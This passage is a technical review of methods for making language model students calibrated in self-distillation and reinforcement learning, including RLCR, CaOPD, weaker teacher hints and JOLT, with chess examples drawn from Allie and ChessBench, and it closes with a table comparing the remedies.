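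The proof shows that the best possible student under this reward is both accurate and calibrated, but not that training will produce that student. At confidence q, a right answer earns 1 − (1 − q)² and a wrong one −q², a difference of 2q. The difference is 1.8 points at 90% confidence but only 0.2 at 10%, so a student that becomes very cautious early in training has less to gain from improving its answers. GRPO partly offsets this by dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. It is unknown whether this weaker incentive caused the losses.

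RLCR reduced the student's calibration error on unfamiliar subjects, but the error remained large. After the student trained on HotpotQA with RLCR, its calibration error averaged 21 points on six other question sets, compared with 46 with the ordinary reward and 40 before training. Its accuracy on those sets was 56.2% with RLCR and 53.9% with the ordinary reward. The student also still gave high confidence to answers that contradicted each other.

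Teaching the student by example how to express uncertainty had a different drawback, lower accuracy on other subjects. Damani and colleagues first fine-tuned a mathematics student on 500 of its own solutions with analyses of uncertainty written by DeepSeek-R1, then applied RLCR. Calibration improved further, but accuracy on other subjects fell to 43.8%, compared with 50.9% for RLCR alone.

### Giving the teacher a weaker hint

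A developer can also change the teacher instead of correcting the percentage. If the student becomes overconfident because its teacher is given the solution, the developer could give the teacher less information. *What Should a Self-Teacher See?* (Tian, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares five kinds of hint for self-distillation on 29,434 mathematics problems and reports scores averaged over three competition tests, for students of three sizes.

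| What the teacher saw | Average length in tokens | 1.7 billion parameters | 4 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 35.9% | 60.3% | 62.1% |
| Full solution | 657 | 43.9% | 63.4% | 66.7% |
| Name of a method or theorem | 39 | 40.8% | 64.1% | 68.2% |
| A way to look at the problem | 25 | 42.8% | 64.8% | 66.9% |
| Type of problem | 18 | 43.6% | 64.6% | 67.2% |
| Final answer only | – | 42.1% | 63.6% | 66.8% |

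The full solution was best for the smallest student, but the two larger students did at least as well with every weaker hint. The differences are small, and each score uses the best of eight checkpoints for each test, which inflates the results for all the methods. Tian and colleagues repeated the training three times for the full solution and for two of the weaker hints, the way to look at the problem and the type of problem. On average, both hints still did better than the full solution for the two larger students.

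For a chess puzzle, a hint that names a method would be "look for a knight fork", in place of Stockfish's principal variation. The scores above measure accuracy, so they do not show whether weaker hints also reduce overconfidence. The argument about helpful hints gives some reason to expect that they do, because the excess confidence in the target depends on how much the hint raises the teacher's chance of success. Knowing that a puzzle involves a fork raises that chance a little, while knowing the winning move raises it to nearly 100%, even though the move is much shorter than a full solution. A developer who wants a calibrated student should therefore worry more about whether the hint contains the answer than about its length.

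### Keeping the teacher close to the student

Ardywibowo, Dalal and Jiao (2026), in *A Good Self-Teacher Meets the Student Where They Are*, let the teacher see a full hint but train it to remain useful to the student. They first work out what an ideal teacher would do:

teacher's probability for an action ∝ student's probability × e^(advantage / β)

The advantage is how much the action improves the student's own expected result, and β controls how far the teacher may move away from the student. Take the earlier student that is equally likely to play a sacrifice or a quiet move. The sacrifice has an advantage of −0.07 because the student usually fails to follow it up, and the quiet move has +0.07. With β = 0.1, the weights are:

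- sacrifice: 0.5 × e^(−0.7) = 0.248
- quiet move: 0.5 × e^(0.7) = 1.007

The ideal teacher plays the quiet move 1.007 / 1.255 = 80% of the time, while Stockfish would always sacrifice. With β = 1, the teacher plays the quiet move 53% of the time, because it has to stay closer to the student's current play. As the student gets better at the follow-up, the advantages change and the teacher starts recommending the sacrifice.

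Measuring these advantages for every word would take too many attempts, so the researchers use an approximation called JOLT, in which one model acts as both teacher and student. As the teacher, it receives the hint, a reward when its own attempt succeeds, and a penalty when its word probabilities differ from the student's. As the student, it learns from the teacher's scores on its own attempts. The mathematical guarantee covers the ideal teacher but not this joint training.

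JOLT reached the accuracy of ordinary reinforcement learning on a mathematics test using one thirteenth as many generated tokens. A version that also rewards the student directly was 4.2 points more accurate than ordinary reinforcement learning on that test and 9.9 points more accurate on AppWorld, which tests the use of apps through software.

Those gains in skill and efficiency may not make the student better calibrated. Keeping the teacher close to the student does not correct overconfidence the student already has. Qwen3-8B was overconfident by 58.7 points on science questions before any distillation, and penalizing the teacher for every departure from that model favors keeping its confidence.

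### Learning from human results instead of engine scores

In chess, the training label can be the result of a human game instead of a Stockfish score, so that it reflects missed follow-ups and blunders. *Human-Aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (Zhang, Jacob and colleagues, 2025) describes Allie, a network with 355 million parameters trained only on human games, 91 million blitz games played on Lichess in 2022.

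Allie takes as input the moves so far, both players' ratings and the time control. It predicts the next move, how long the player will think, and the result, from −1 if Black wins to +1 if White wins. Training penalises the squared error of the predicted result, so the best prediction is the average result of games with the same inputs. If White wins 60% of those games, draws 10% and loses 30%, the average is 0.60 − 0.30 = 0.30. A winning sacrifice that players with those ratings usually misplay therefore gets a low value without anyone having to label it as difficult.

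Allie's predictions correlated with game results about as well as scores from a million-position Stockfish search, and sometimes slightly better. The researchers think this is because Allie receives the players' ratings. However, correlation does not measure calibration. If every prediction were half as far from zero as it should be, the correlation would be the same.

*Well-Calibrated Result Probabilities and Human Move Prediction for Elite Classical Chess* (2026) measures the calibration of a model that predicts the results of classical games between players rated at least 2400. The model learned from about 266,000 such games, using Stockfish's evaluations and the output of a network that imitates humans as inputs. On 4.17 million positions from other games, its expected calibration error was 0.002, or 0.2 percentage points. This is excellent, although a forecast that only repeated the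 overall rates of wins, draws and losses could also have a low calibration error. The positions also provide less evidence than the same number of independent results would, because all positions from one game share a single result.

Human results also depend on factors outside the position, such as the players' remaining time and strength. In *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess* (2026), a model given the players' clock times predicted the right outcome 64.9% of the time, compared with 60.8% for a model without them. Much of the difference came from games in which a player was short of time. *Engine-Equal, Human-Unequal* accounts for player strength by calculating the score White should expect from the ratings and time control, then measuring how far the actual results depart from it. A student trained on raw results without this information would wrongly attribute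 the effects of the players' strength and remaining time to the position.

### The cost in playing strength

Allie played thousands of blitz games against people on Lichess. The table gives its estimated rating against two groups of opponents.

| Version of Allie | Against players rated about 1100 | Against players rated about 2500 |
|---|---|---|
| Moves sampled to match the opponent's level | 1134 | 2136 |
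| Most probable move, set to level 2500 | 1799 | 2260 |
| Search of 50 simulations per move | 1180 | 2318 |
| Search that runs longer where a person would think longer | 1196 | 2528 |

The largest ChessBench student, which learned from Stockfish's scores, reached a rating of 2895 on Lichess. Allie's best version without search is rated more than 600 points lower. This gap only roughly measures how much strength a student loses by learning from human labels, because Allie also imitates human moves, and its makers wanted it to match its opponents instead of beating them. Nobody seems to have trained two otherwise identical networks, one on engine scores and one on results.

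A developer may be able to avoid part of the loss. A student could learn its moves from Stockfish and only its forecasts from the results of human games, much as the model for elite games uses Stockfish's evaluations as inputs. But those forecasts would be right for the people who played the games. A student that finds the follow-up to a sacrifice less often than they do would still be overconfident about its own chances.

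The student's confidence can be corrected as in CaOPD, by basing its target on the student's own results. If the student plays eight games from a position and scores three wins, one draw and four losses, its target is 3.5/8, or 44%. These games take much more computation than eight attempts at a puzzle, and the result also depends on the opponent, which the developer has to choose.

A model that predicts results well may still not play at the intended level. In *Spending 10 months building the most human-like chess bot*, Marcus (2026) graded a newer version, Allie 2.0, at 99 out of 100 for predicting who wins but only 48 for matching the strength of human players. Marcus gave Chessbook-1 grades of 97 and 81 on the same measures, but he also built that model and devised the grades.

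### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | What it needs | What improved | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaOPD | About eight checked attempts per question | Stated confidence, at almost no cost in accuracy | Large errors on individual answers and new tasks |
| Brier penalty | A check on every answer | Stated confidence, at a cost of 0.2 to 8.7 points of accuracy | Large errors on new tasks |
| Weaker hints | A model or person to write the hints | Accuracy of larger students | Confidence the student already had |
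| Teacher close to the student | Rewards for the teacher's own attempts | Accuracy and training cost | Confidence the student already had |
| Human results as labels | Many games, with ratings and preferably clock times | Forecasts of human games | The student's own chances, and probably some playing strength |

For chess puzzles, CaOPD and the Brier penalty look most practical, since a program can check the final move with very little computation. In ordinary positions, the check should accept any move that barely lowers the winning chances, or the student will learn to doubt good moves that aren't Stockfish's first choice. In both cases, the percentage is the student's confidence that its move is good, not the probability that White will win, which requires game results.

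Neither method corrects the explanation that the student writes before its confidence figure. CaOPD deliberately leaves the training of the reasoning unchanged, and an example from Zhang and colleagues shows the consequence. When a user asks for the text of Proverbs 18:24, the ordinary student and the corrected one both get the request wrong by adding a translation and a language that the user never asked for. The ordinary student states 100% confidence and the corrected one 10%, but the sentence of reasoning before the figure is the same, word for word. A corrected chess student could likewise write "the attack wins by force" and then "Confidence: 0.375", so the correction would not help a learner who reads the explanation and ignores the number.

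Zhang and colleagues suggest giving each step of the reasoning its own confidence, but have not tried it. For chess, a program could have the student explain a position eight times and use tools like those of Hebbar and colleagues to count how often its claims about forks and undefended pieces are true. The program could then delete a claim that usually fails this check, or reword it as a possibility.

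Claims such as "Black's pieces are well-placed" can't be checked this way. For questions without a checker, Zhang and colleagues tried counting how often the student's answers agreed with the teacher's. This worked nearly as well on the science questions, with a calibration error of 27.1 points instead of 26.6, because the teacher could see the right answer. In chess prose, the teacher may be wrong too. If its explanation calls a knight on f8 unmoved, a student that repeats the mistake eight times would learn to state it with 100% confidence.
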